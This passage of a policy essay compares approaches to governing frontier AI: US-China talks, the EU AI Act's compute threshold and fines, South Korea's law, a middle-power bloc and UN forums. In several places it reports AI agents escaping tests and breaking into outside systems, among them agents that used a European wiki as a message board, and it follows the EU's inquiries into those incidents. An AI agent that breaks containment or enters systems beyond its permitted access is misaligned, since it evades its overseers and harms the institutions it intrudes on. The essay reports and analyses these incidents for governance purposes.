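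An agreement on biological weapons looks more promising. Neither government gains if a terrorist uses a model to design a pathogen, and Bessent's original idea of a protocol against non-state actors would fit this danger well. The Shanghai laboratory and most American companies already have thresholds for it. But the American order doesn't cover it, so Bessent would have to rely on the companies' own written policies or ask for a new mandate.

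A compute threshold would be simpler. According to GCSP, TC260's framework has a separate tier for advanced systems at around 10²⁶ operations, close to the figure in the California and New York laws. Even with similar numbers, the two governments may disagree about which developers the threshold would cover. American chip controls limit the computing power available to Chinese developers, who have had to use it more efficiently. A Chinese model could therefore fall below the threshold and still have abilities close to those of an American model above it. Beijing could accept such a rule fairly easily, while Washington would probably want a test of ability as well.

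Neither side could offer much that already binds its own companies. Compliance with the American order is voluntary. GCSP credits the Shanghai laboratory with requiring tests for extreme risks before release, but the laboratory can require them only for its own models. Several leading Chinese developers had published no framework by the summer. GCSP's commentary also promotes a global compact proposed by the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, so GCSP has some reason to make the Chinese and American documents look alike.

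### The Indian objection

*AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), a commentary in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, criticizes the two-party approach and compares the incident channel with the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. The hotline worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like, but nobody has yet defined an AI incident. Even if the two governments did define one, other states would have no way to check what the two told each other. The larger risk, according to the commentary, is that a dialogue about stability between two powers could turn into an effort to set rules for everyone else.

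The Australian portal shows what other states stand to lose. If an American company's agents broke into a ministry in Beijing, Washington could use the channel to explain, but it would have promised Kenya nothing if they broke into one in Nairobi. The channel covers the two countries best able to investigate an intrusion themselves and leaves out those that most need to be told what happened.

A successful deal might worry other states more than a failed one. Bessent's first aim was to keep advanced models from non-state actors, and nobody can keep an open-weight model from them. A serious agreement on his terms would therefore put pressure on China to stop its laboratories releasing their best models openly. Those are the advanced models that a developer in Nairobi or Jakarta can most easily get, and the only ones that Washington can't switch off. There may be good reasons for such a limit,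 especially for biology, but Kenya and Indonesia would bear much of the burden without having been consulted.

The Tribune does see a limit to collusion, because the two powers compete for markets and still disagree about open models and export controls. China has a commercial reason to keep supplying customers whom Washington has cut off. That should protect other states from a deal that merely shuts them out, though less so if a frightening incident gave both governments the same motive.

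The charge of a monopoly is premature for now, because the two governments have published no joint rule that others could be forced to accept. The Tribune nevertheless advises India to act before they publish one, using its position between the two powers to influence what "incident" and "capability threshold" mean while both terms are still unsettled. India has joined Pax Silica but stayed out of China's World AI Cooperation Organisation, so it would have to do this mostly through its own diplomacy.

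### Whether others could join later

Defenders of the bilateral route can reply that a small agreement between rivals gives other states something to build on. GCSP makes a similar argument about regulation in general. It says governments began with narrow, practical measures in civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance, and added to them over time. These examples support starting with a narrow subject more than they support starting with two countries, because a larger group of states worked on the international rules in all three fields.

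Other states might also benefit without taking part. If American and Chinese laboratories both held back models that could help someone make a biological weapon, people in Brazil would be safer too, and Brazil could still set stricter rules at home. But an agreement is a "floor" only if other countries remain free to ask for more, as they would with a shared minimum of testing. If the two governments agreed to limit who may have a model, Brazil could not order either of them to release it.

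The two governments could show in several ways that they intended to include other states. The easiest would be to publish their definition of an incident and promise to warn any state whose systems a model had entered. They could adapt GCSP's suggested list of incidents, which includes stolen model weights, harmful autonomous cyber attacks and failed biological safeguards, with about 72 hours to report. This would keep Kenya and Kazakhstan properly informed. The two governments could also consult them by publishing a draft threshold and inviting comments before adopting it.

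China and the United States could let other states help draft testing standards by bringing whatever testing methods they agree on to the ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI, where Brazil and India can propose changes and vote. For other states to help decide the capability threshold, the US-China agreement would need a clause letting them join with a vote on later revisions.

Neither government has announced any of these steps, and Washington has asked G20 members not to create new oversight bodies, which suggests it is reluctant to take them. India could find out how firm that position is by asking for the smallest step, a warning whenever an American company learns that its model has broken into an Indian system. Such a warning would not slow any laboratory or reveal any test, so Washington would find it hard to refuse on the grounds it has given so far.

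## The European position: binding rules for whoever sells in the market

The European Union (EU) wrote its own threshold for frontier models into law in 2024, without waiting for the United States and China to agree on one. Most regulators were still issuing ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations at the time, as Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*.

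The European position is that a government can bind a laboratory it does not host if the laboratory wants to sell in its market. If Anthropic trains a model in the United States and wants to sell it to a bank in Frankfurt, the EU can set conditions for the sale. The same conditions apply to a Chinese developer and to the French developer Mistral. Brazil and Indonesia have reason to watch how well this works, because they too have customers but no frontier laboratories.

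### From 10²⁵ operations to a fine

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), usually called the AI Act, sets rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build into their products. Every provider of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A provider based outside the EU must normally also appoint a representative inside it.

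Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". Under the official text of *Article 51* published by the European Commission, the EU's executive, a model is presumed to belong in that group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations in total. On the assumptions used earlier for chip caps, 50,000 H100s would pass that threshold in about six days. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider may contest the presumption by showing that the model's abilities do not present a systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

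The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts. It considers the model's size, training data, benchmark results and reach, and presumes a large reach once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. The Commission could use this power on efficient Chinese models that fall below the threshold.

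The Commission changes the threshold by adopting a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object within three months, or six if they ask for more time. The law requires the Commission to update the number when necessary to reflect the state of the art. In *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the Commission described 10²⁵ as an initial threshold and wrote that a handful of companies were developing models above it. By June 2025, at least 30 models had passed it, according to estimates that Sexton cites, but the text in force in July 2026 still had 10²⁵.

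A provider of a model with systemic risk must test it, including with simulated attacks, and assess and reduce the risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties apply even if the provider publishes the weights. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes that the exemptions for open-source models do not cover models with systemic risk. The duties began on 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply.

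The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on 2 August 2026. According to Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, the Commission's AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through others, and order a company to reduce risks. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn or recalled. Under the European Union's *Article 93 Power to request measures* (2024), the Commission can require risk reduction only if its evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern.

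The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The same maximum applies to breaking the main rules, misleading the AI Office and refusing it access to a model.

### Thirteen chairs and nearly a thousand participants

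The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI explains what an adequate risk assessment looks like in more detail than the Act does, and a company can sign the Code to show that it complies with the law. Outsiders can count the participants in the Code's drafting, which is rare for frontier AI rules.

In July 2024 the AI Office invited developers, companies that build on their models, civil society groups, copyright holders and academics to apply to take part. Nearly 1,000 participants joined, along with representatives of the member states and European and international observers. In four working groups, they commented on three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. The developers also had separate workshops with the chairs, an advantage that campaign groups criticised.

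Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs did the drafting. All were based in Europe or North America, among them Yoshua Bengio of the International AI Safety Report. The Commission doesn't appear to have published a breakdown of the thousand participants by country, so it is unclear how many came from Africa, Asia or Latin America.

| Stage | Who acted | Level for a state such as Kenya |
|---|---|---|
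| Passing the Act, with its compute threshold | European Parliament and member states | Informed |
| Writing the Code | 13 chairs and vice-chairs | Informed |
| Commenting on drafts | Nearly 1,000 participants, plus observers | Consulted, if it had an observer |
| Approving the Code | Commission and member states | Informed |
| Setting capability thresholds under the Code | Each company | Informed, if the company publishes them |
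| Changing the compute threshold | Commission, unless Parliament or member states object | Informed |

A Kenyan university could have commented, but that would not have amounted to consulting Kenya's government. Still, the process was more open than the drafting of the White House framework.

The Commission published the final Code on 10 July 2025. Its first list of signatories, three weeks later, had 26 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and no leading Chinese developer was on the list. The Act still binds all these companies if they sell in Europe, whether or not they signed.

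The Code covers more kinds of harm than the American bills do. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the American think tank CSIS, compares the Code with six state bills and finds that the EU adds large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. The current American bills define a catastrophe as more than 50 to 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, whereas the EU also counts disrupted infrastructure and environmental harm.

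However, the Code lets each company decide the level of ability at which a model becomes too dangerous, as California does. In a passage that METR quotes, signatories define their own risk tiers, which must be measurable and include at least one tier that the model has not reached. Unlike California, the Commission can test the model itself and demand more safeguards if it finds the company's choice too lax.

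### Enforcement so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies in the EU. (Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which was a Saturday.) Some requests concerned security, outside testing and how companies monitor models already on sale. Others, sent to more than 30 companies, concerned copyright and training data. The recipients included Chinese companies, so the EU has put legally backed questions to developers that the safety institutes' network has no power to question.

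The more serious cases began with models that escaped from tests. In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about agents that used a European wiki as a message board. The Act requires such reports "without undue delay", but the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when it had received this one. On 11 September he told reporters that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models."

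By mid-October the AI Office had found the documents volunteered by OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient and sent both companies requests, according to a Euronews report relayed in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 6 November it asked them how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, admitted that the Commission had sometimes learned of cases from the press, and said the companies themselves did not always know what their agents were doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

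The companies replied on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies. It has not yet fined either company over the incidents.

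A fine would raise an unsettled legal question. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue the exemption covers a model that breaks out of a test. But Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its sale and use. The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested the Commission could treat the break-ins as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

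The Commission's argument is stronger if the escaped model, or a later version of it, was already on sale in Europe. If the company never offered the model there, a recall would be pointless, and it is less clear that the provider's duties had begun. A law based on market access deals better with products than with accidents in foreign laboratories, because an agent running in California can damage a server in Vienna whether or not Europeans can buy the model.

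The rule on outside testing may also have a gap. Virkkunen described external testing of very capable models as an obligation under the Act, but CSIS points out that the Act's text does not mandate third-party evaluations. The detailed commitment is in the Code, so a company that has not signed it might argue that its own staff can do the testing.

### South Korea's higher threshold

South Korea adopted its own compute threshold through its AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. The government's decree sets it at 10²⁶ operations and adds conditions about how advanced the system is and how seriously it could affect people's lives, safety or rights. Korean officials reportedly said at the start that no existing model met all the conditions. Korean companies build large models, but none was on Sexton's list of frontier models.

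| | European Union | South Korea | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁵, presumption only | 10²⁶, with further conditions | 10²⁶ |
| Main duty | Test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents | Assess and reduce risks, monitor incidents, send the results to the science ministry | Publish a safety framework and comply with it |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | 30 million won, about $20,000 | $1 million per violation |

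Large foreign providers must appoint a representative in South Korea, and the ministry can order a company to correct a breach. But the fine for ignoring an order is tiny for a frontier developer, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. South Korea has shown that a state without a leading laboratory can set a threshold and a duty, but not yet that it can make a reluctant American company comply.

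### When a company stays away

The obvious weakness of the European method is that a company can refuse to sell in the EU. In July 2024 Meta announced that it would not release its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, there. It blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. That dispute was mainly about privacy law, but a developer could respond to the AI Act in the same way. The Act lets the Commission order a company to withdraw a model from the European market, but not to release one. The Commission also could not have restored Fable 5 after the American order in June.

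Regnier came closest to an official reply in September, when journalists asked him about calls to slow the development of frontier models. According to Politis' *Καινοτομία στην AI μόνο με αυστηρή συμμόρφωση στην Ευρωπαϊκή Ένωση*, he said that the EU wanted the newest models but would not relax its safety standards, and that companies had to prove their services safe. On this view, Europe must sometimes accept a delayed model to keep the rule. Defenders can add that a company that leaves Europe loses its customers there to competitors.

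This is a reasonable reply for a chatbot, which has many substitutes, but it is less convincing for a model that finds security flaws, because a European hospital without it may face attackers who have something similar. Regnier also said that the EU had access to most of the latest models. In May, European institutions had mostly been unable to get the earlier Mythos, but by 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing both Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. These tests do not give hospitals a model to use. There is also no public evidence that the Act, whose enforcement powers had begun in August, brought about ENISA's access.

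### Why Kenya cannot simply copy the law

Kenya could pass the same articles with the same 3% fine, but the threat would be weaker. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer earns 20% of its revenue in the EU and 0.2% in Kenya. The maximum fine would equal about eight weeks of its EU sales and 15 years of its Kenyan sales, so the developer would have good reason to pay and stay in the EU, but to leave Kenya. If it had no office or bank account in the country, Kenya might not be able to collect the fine.

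A European official could answer that smaller states don't need to repeat the whole process. Once a company has written a risk assessment for the EU, sharing a copy with another government takes little extra work, and Kenya could require one from any company that wants a government contract. Brazil or India could ask for more, since a developer would find it harder to give up their customers. Several states could also make the same demand together.

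Smaller states would learn more from this, provided companies agreed to share papers that may contain trade secrets and details of attacks. But Kenya would get answers only to the questions Europe had chosen. If it cared most about mass fraud, it would still have to persuade the developer to run a new test, with much less bargaining power than the Commission.

### European rules outside Europe

Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Kazakhstan have no vote in the European Parliament or among the EU's member states. European rules may still affect their residents, because a developer that adds a safeguard for Europe will often find it cheaper to keep one version of the model for everyone. A safeguard that makes sense to a regulator in Brussels could then cause the model to refuse a legitimate request from a doctor in Jakarta.

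The European reply is that the Act binds companies only when they do business in the EU, and that every other state remains free to write stricter rules, looser ones or none. This is legally correct, and the Act is less intrusive than an American chip licence. Few companies in poorer countries will face the heavier duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the provider's duties only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute. To exceed that limit with a model at the 10²⁵ threshold, a start-up in Nairobi would need to run 1,000 H100s for over three months.

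The law's benefits mostly stop at the EU's border, though. Incident reports go to the AI Office and national authorities, and Virkkunen asked OpenAI and Anthropic which incidents had occurred in Europe. If the companies mention a break-in at a Kenyan ministry in their replies, the Act does not oblige the Commission to warn Kenya.

Europe could fix part of this without giving other countries a vote on its laws. The drafters expected the AI Office to review the Code at least every two years, so a first revision could come in 2027. The office could reserve some vice-chair seats for experts from outside Europe and North America, and publish how many participants come from each country. Brazil and Kenya would then have people among the drafters for the first time, although the Commission and the member states would still decide whether to approve the text.

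## The view that middle powers should act as a bloc

On 21 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission called for every frontier developer to test its models before release, much as the EU requires of developers that sell there. They also suggested an international institution to oversee the most capable models. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, led the initiative, and Stubb's office published the text as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Støre had explained his reason five days earlier, telling a Norwegian news agency that the government would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had said they were losing control of what they made (Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026)).

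The signatories made three requests:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by experts with enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
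- UN members should build on existing bodies and "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

The third request is cautiously worded, but Støre went further in public and compared the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

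Hindustan Times (2026) points out that the Call is not binding, sets no thresholds and creates no agency or testing regime. The signatories also did not settle who would measure a model, who could call the meeting, or whether the developer would have to withhold the model while governments talked.

Those details affect when governments would meet. In the British test of Mythos Preview, the earlier version finished in 3 of 10 runs and the later one in 6. With a threshold of "finishes at least once", governments would have met in April, after the first result. With "finishes half the time", they would have met in May at the earliest. By either date, Anthropic had already given the model to selected organisations.

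Even so, such a meeting would help Kenya and Kazakhstan, which may now learn about a dangerous model from the press, because they would be consulted instead of just informed. To take part in deciding, they would need a vote at a meeting that could delay a release, which the Call does not propose.

### Who signed

The first list has 22 names from 20 countries and the EU, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) gives the same count, while Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission. France is not on the list, but Macron presented a separate declaration in Paris seven weeks later.

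More than 30 political leaders had endorsed the Call by 30 October, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). That is plausible because the Call was still open for endorsement, but the article does not name the newcomers. The table sorts the first list. The US government does not publish a list of countries it trusts with models, so the sorting is a judgement based on alliances, chip rules and Pax Silica.

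| Standing with Washington | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Partner states | Australia, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Netherlands, Norway, Spain |
| Doubtful cases | Bahrain, Singapore, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |
| Non-partner states | Kazakhstan, Kenya, Moldova, South Africa |

Kazakhstan could arguably move up a row because it has joined Pax Silica, but it still needs licences for its chips. Partner states make up more than half the list whichever row Kazakhstan is in. The list includes no Latin American country, and Singapore is the only one from South, South-East or East Asia.

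Stanciuc names six large countries that did not sign: the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India. Brazil, Indonesia and South Korea are also missing from the first list of signatories. None of these governments appears to have given a public reason. The American reason is easy to guess from Trump's speeches. Britain may have wanted to stay free to pursue its own initiative, since its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the same week that he hoped to broker a global agreement. India's reasons are harder to guess, and India matters more to a bloc than most of the countries that signed.

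Of the five non-partner states this subject most clearly affects, Kenya and Kazakhstan endorsed the text, though it is unclear whether either helped draft it. Brazil, India and Indonesia were only informed, unless they signed later.

### The case for a third group

Supporters of a bloc made their argument well before the Call. At Davos in January 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both said they would welcome slower progress. Hassabis said slowing down would take international cooperation, and Amodei thought a binding agreement among rivals would be very hard to get. *Le medie potenze possono salvare la governance dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2026), a commentary in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio, concluded that the coordination would have to come from elsewhere. It argued that middle powers can convene others without being suspected of wanting to dominate,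 and that their combined markets are large enough to enforce a standard.

Mint's *With China and the US locked in an AI race*, a commentary written after the New Delhi summit in February, adds that each superpower can use the other's progress as an excuse not to slow down. It dismisses the summit's closing declaration as empty language that dozens of countries could sign without changing anything.

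The argument from neutrality is weaker than it looks, because some middle powers have AI developers of their own. Canada has Cohere, and the Emirates have G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute. These developers would gain if their American competitors had to wait for a test and they did not, so an American developer might well doubt that the bloc was acting only for safety. The argument from market size avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the bloc's motives.

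### Selling to the whole bloc or to none of it

Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr turned that argument into a proposal in a Project Syndicate commentary, summarised by PYMNTS. They want middle powers to make access to their combined markets conditional on agreed safety requirements, including mandatory testing before release and independent audits. Governments would also pool money for their safety institutes, share testing facilities and set up a common system for reporting incidents. LaForge and Orr hope for agreed red lines by the Geneva summit in June 2027.

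They name India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's member states as possible members. Of these, only South Africa and eight of the EU's 27 states were on the Call's first list of signatories, although the Commission also signed. The proposal therefore depends on several large markets whose governments had not yet endorsed the Call, a much milder text.

The bloc would first need a common test or an agreement to accept each other's results. Otherwise a developer would face different tests in Brasília, Seoul and Pretoria. The network of safety institutes has already published guidance on methods, and five of its ten members (Australia, Canada, the EU, Kenya and Singapore) are on the Call's list. But Britain, which ran the most informative public tests of Mythos, is not on the list. The EU might also have to change its law, because the AI Act's text does not require outside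 testing.

The US government could make the condition impossible to meet. If a letter like the one Anthropic received in June covered an unreleased model, the developer could not give that model to testers in Ottawa or Nairobi. The bloc would then have to drop the condition or turn away a company that was willing to cooperate.

The members would also have to agree on what triggers a test. The EU's compute threshold is 10²⁵ training operations and South Korea's is 10²⁶, and many more models pass the lower one. Pooled institutes could examine a handful of models closely, but for dozens they would probably have to rely on the companies' own tests. A capability threshold would fit the purpose better, but finding out whether a model has crossed one requires testing it, so the bloc would still need a simpler rule for choosing which models to test.

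The hardest part of acting as a bloc would be agreeing to refuse a product. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer earns 20% of its revenue in the EU, 5% in Japan, 4% in India, 3% in South Korea, 2% in Brazil and 0.5% in South Africa. Suppose also that meeting the bloc's conditions would cost it a quarter of a year's revenue, mostly through delay. If it ignored them, it would lose a year's sales in every market that refused the model.

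| Markets that refuse the model | Revenue at risk | Cheaper choice for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| EU alone | 20% | Ignore the conditions |
| All six | 34.5% | Comply |
| All except Japan and India | 25.5% | Comply |
| All except Japan, India and South Korea | 22.5% | Ignore the conditions |
| All except the EU | 14.5% | Ignore the conditions |

If the conditions cost only a tenth of a year's revenue, the EU could impose them alone. A bloc is therefore most useful for imposing demanding rules, such as long tests or expensive safeguards, which its members would also find hardest to agree on.

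Each member would be tempted to let the others refuse a model while admitting it themselves. India, for example, could keep the model available to its programmers and hospitals and still benefit if pressure from the other members made it safer. The members could reduce this temptation by agreeing that none of them has to refuse a model until countries representing enough of the market have joined.

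Refusal also hurts the state that refuses. In *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026), the columnist Gideon Rachman argues that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. A government whose tax office and banks run on an American model cannot easily refuse the next version, especially if the supplier then stops maintaining the old one.

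The bloc would find open-weight models harder to control. It could stop a company from selling access to a model on the company's servers, but anyone can download published weights from abroad. If the bloc applied its conditions only to closed models, it would push customers towards open ones that it had not tested, many of them Chinese. It could forbid its own banks and hospitals to use untested weights, but the ban would not stop criminals from using them.

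### What governments have done

Canada has been the most active in forming smaller groups, and it started before the Call. In February 2026 it launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance with Germany to strengthen cooperation on advanced technology among "trusted partners" (Canada NewsWire, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). Five days later, Canadian and Norwegian ministers meeting in New Delhi agreed to explore Norway's participation (Government of Canada, *Canada-Norway Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation*). Canada reached a similar agreement with Finland in April (Government of Canada, *Canada-Finland Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation*, 2026).

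The two statements use nearly the same terms. The ministers will explore working together on frontier models that have safety as a "foundational design principle", and on research, investment and the use of AI in public services. The terms would not require a company to submit a model for testing. The agreements could still help a bloc in the long run, because states with good models of their own can more easily refuse models from elsewhere.

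Soon after the Call, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, gave a speech at Chatham House, a British think tank, calling for coalitions of like-minded countries to build and govern secure, democratic technology. Chatham House notes that the Call's signatories include non-democracies such as Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Solomon therefore has to choose between a coalition of democracies, which would be easier to hold together, and one that includes all the signatories.

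Britain would bring its testing institute to any bloc, but Burnham seems to prefer a global agreement. He told the UN General Assembly that Britain would lead work on one, and he plans to pursue it through the British G20 presidency in 2027. The G20 works by consensus and includes the United States and China, so either could block a text, whereas a bloc is meant to act without their permission. The British government is also considering a law that would require companies to report serious incidents, and other governments could copy it without waiting for anyone else.

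The main text since October is the Paris declaration of 9 November. According to NTV Haber's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026), six governments signed it that day: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. All except France were also on the Call's first list. The leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone also took part in the meeting.

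Some of the Paris promises would be useful to a bloc. ABC Color reports that governments will open confidential channels for whistleblowers, study a new mechanism for cooperating on incidents, and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. A clear liability rule could let Kenya seek compensation if an American company's agents damaged a ministry's computers in Nairobi. But Kenya did not sign, and neither did the United States, where Kenya would probably have to sue the company.

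The declaration does much less than LaForge and Orr want. It does not make market access depend on a test, and Libnanews points out that the French presidency's announcement included no timetable or sanctions. After the meeting, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. That is a reasonable position for a country with its own safety institute, but it makes a common trigger less likely. The EU, whose market any such bloc would need, had no official representative at the meeting, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. No group of middle powers appears to have published a draft agreement on market access since then.

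### AlgorithmWatch's objection

AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights organisation in Berlin, thinks the signatories have proposed the wrong remedy. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, welcomed their concern but said that governments were losing control of companies, not of a technology. He argued that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate, while the companies carried on undisturbed. According to the Swiss financial site cash.ch, he wants the EU and the United States to enforce existing European rules and hacking laws, and to make developers liable. He said the irresponsible conduct would soon end if executives faced prison or their companies faced fines in the billions.

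This criticism applies best to Ursula von der Leyen. She signed the Call as president of the Commission, which gained its enforcement powers in August but had not fined OpenAI or Anthropic over their escaped agents by early December. The Call does not prevent it from doing so, and other governments would learn more about what they can demand from a prompt decision than from another declaration.

Existing law may give Spielkamp less than he hopes. The AI Act caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide turnover, so only a company with a turnover above about €33 billion could be fined €1 billion. Hacking laws usually require intent, and a prosecutor would struggle to show that anyone at a company meant an agent to break out of a test. Stricter liability would avoid that difficulty but would need new legislation in many countries.

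The laws he has in mind are also European and American. If the EU and the United States enforced them, people in Indonesia would probably be safer, but Indonesia would have no say in which cases they pursued first. Supporters of the Call can add that much of it needs no treaty. Governments could start sharing incident reports next month, and each could require testing under its own law.

### A bloc with rich leaders

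Joining the bloc might do little to change the position of poorer states. In the worked example, the EU could bring the arrangement down by leaving, but South Africa's departure would have no effect, and Kenya's market is smaller than South Africa's. In a bloc whose leverage is its customers' spending, the members with the largest markets tend to have the most influence, and the governments with the most experienced testers would probably write the first drafts of its tests. Kenya would still have to persuade other governments to adopt a threshold for mass fraud, although Germany and Canada might be more receptive than Washington.

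A refusal would also harm poorer members more. A German company that loses access to an American model can switch to Mistral's or pay for a custom system, but a clinic in rural Kenya may lose the only affordable product that worked in Swahili.

The signatories seem to have expected this complaint. They wrote that oversight should not widen the gap in access to AI's benefits, and asked that countries in all regions have access to trusted evaluation. But the Call names no fund, laboratory or deadline. Canada has built its new alliance with Germany and sought out Norway and Finland, all of which have expertise. LaForge and Orr's shared testing facilities would do more for Kenya, provided Kenyan staff could work in them and help choose the tests.

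Supporters can reply that Kenya and Kazakhstan would gain from joining even with little influence. Acting alone, neither could make a frontier developer submit to a test. As members they would at least see the test results, and a developer that wanted to punish either of them for refusing a model would have to deal with all the members. They have also endorsed the Call before anyone has drafted the institution's rules, whereas the states that joined Pax Silica in 2026 signed a finished text. When he signed for Singapore, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said governments must keep finding practical ways to involve more countries, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

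Kenya can use that early position to ask for terms while the larger members still want signatures. It could ask for an equal vote on capability thresholds, even if the members that run the laboratories keep control of the test methods. It could also ask for a promise that no member has to refuse a model until the bloc has found a substitute for that member's hospitals. Germany and Canada could grant both requests without giving up any of their own market. If they refused, Kenya would have good reason to take its case to a forum where its vote already counts as much as theirs.

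## A seat for every state: the United Nations and China's new organisation

Kenya's vote in the UN General Assembly counts as much as Germany's, Canada's or the United States'. People who want a universal forum for AI likewise believe that everyone who has to live with a technology should have an equal say in its rules, whoever builds it. "Every nation needs a seat at the table," the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told a conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The conference marked the launch of a Chinese-led body that promises every nation a seat. Ten days earlier, the UN had finished the first meeting of its own forum.

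This principle is based on who bears the harm, so it does not require every state to be good at testing models. An AI-assisted attack would harm a clinic in Nairobi as much as one in Ohio, but only the Ohio clinic's owner can vote against the officials who allowed the model's release.

The principle is about people, but the UN gives each state one vote, so India has the same vote as Dominica despite having about 20,000 times as many people. Equal votes also don't reflect how much each country is affected. A country whose banks all run on American models has more at stake than one with few computers online. But governments would probably never agree on a formula for measuring exposure, and they already accept one vote per state.

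### The Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel

In August 2025 the General Assembly created two bodies by consensus in resolution 79/325, which covers only non-military AI. One of them, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is an annual meeting for all 193 member states, companies, researchers and civil society groups. Its purpose, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, is to discuss international cooperation and share best practices. The proposed themes included gaps in capacity, open-source models, and safe and trustworthy AI. The first co-chairs were Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia.

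The Dialogue has no voting rule because it takes no binding decisions. Under the resolution, the co-chairs write a summary of the discussion and can record a disagreement without settling it. They also consult governments on priorities for AI governance. The results will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement that called for the Dialogue. The review will take place during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027.

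*Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL:Talk!, 2026) reports that more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states came to the first Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Governments there could not agree even on basic principles. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI rules grounded in human rights law. The Group of 77 and China, which speaks for more than 130 developing countries, including Brazil, India, Indonesia and Kenya, did not mention human rights in its statement, and neither did Japan or Türkiye. The next Dialogue will be in New York in May 2027.

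Many governments called for some coordination of their rules, but EJIL:Talk! found very little in their statements about which forum should keep AI from becoming a threat to peace or security. The one recurring theme was universal access to the technology, along with each state's ability to set conditions on it.

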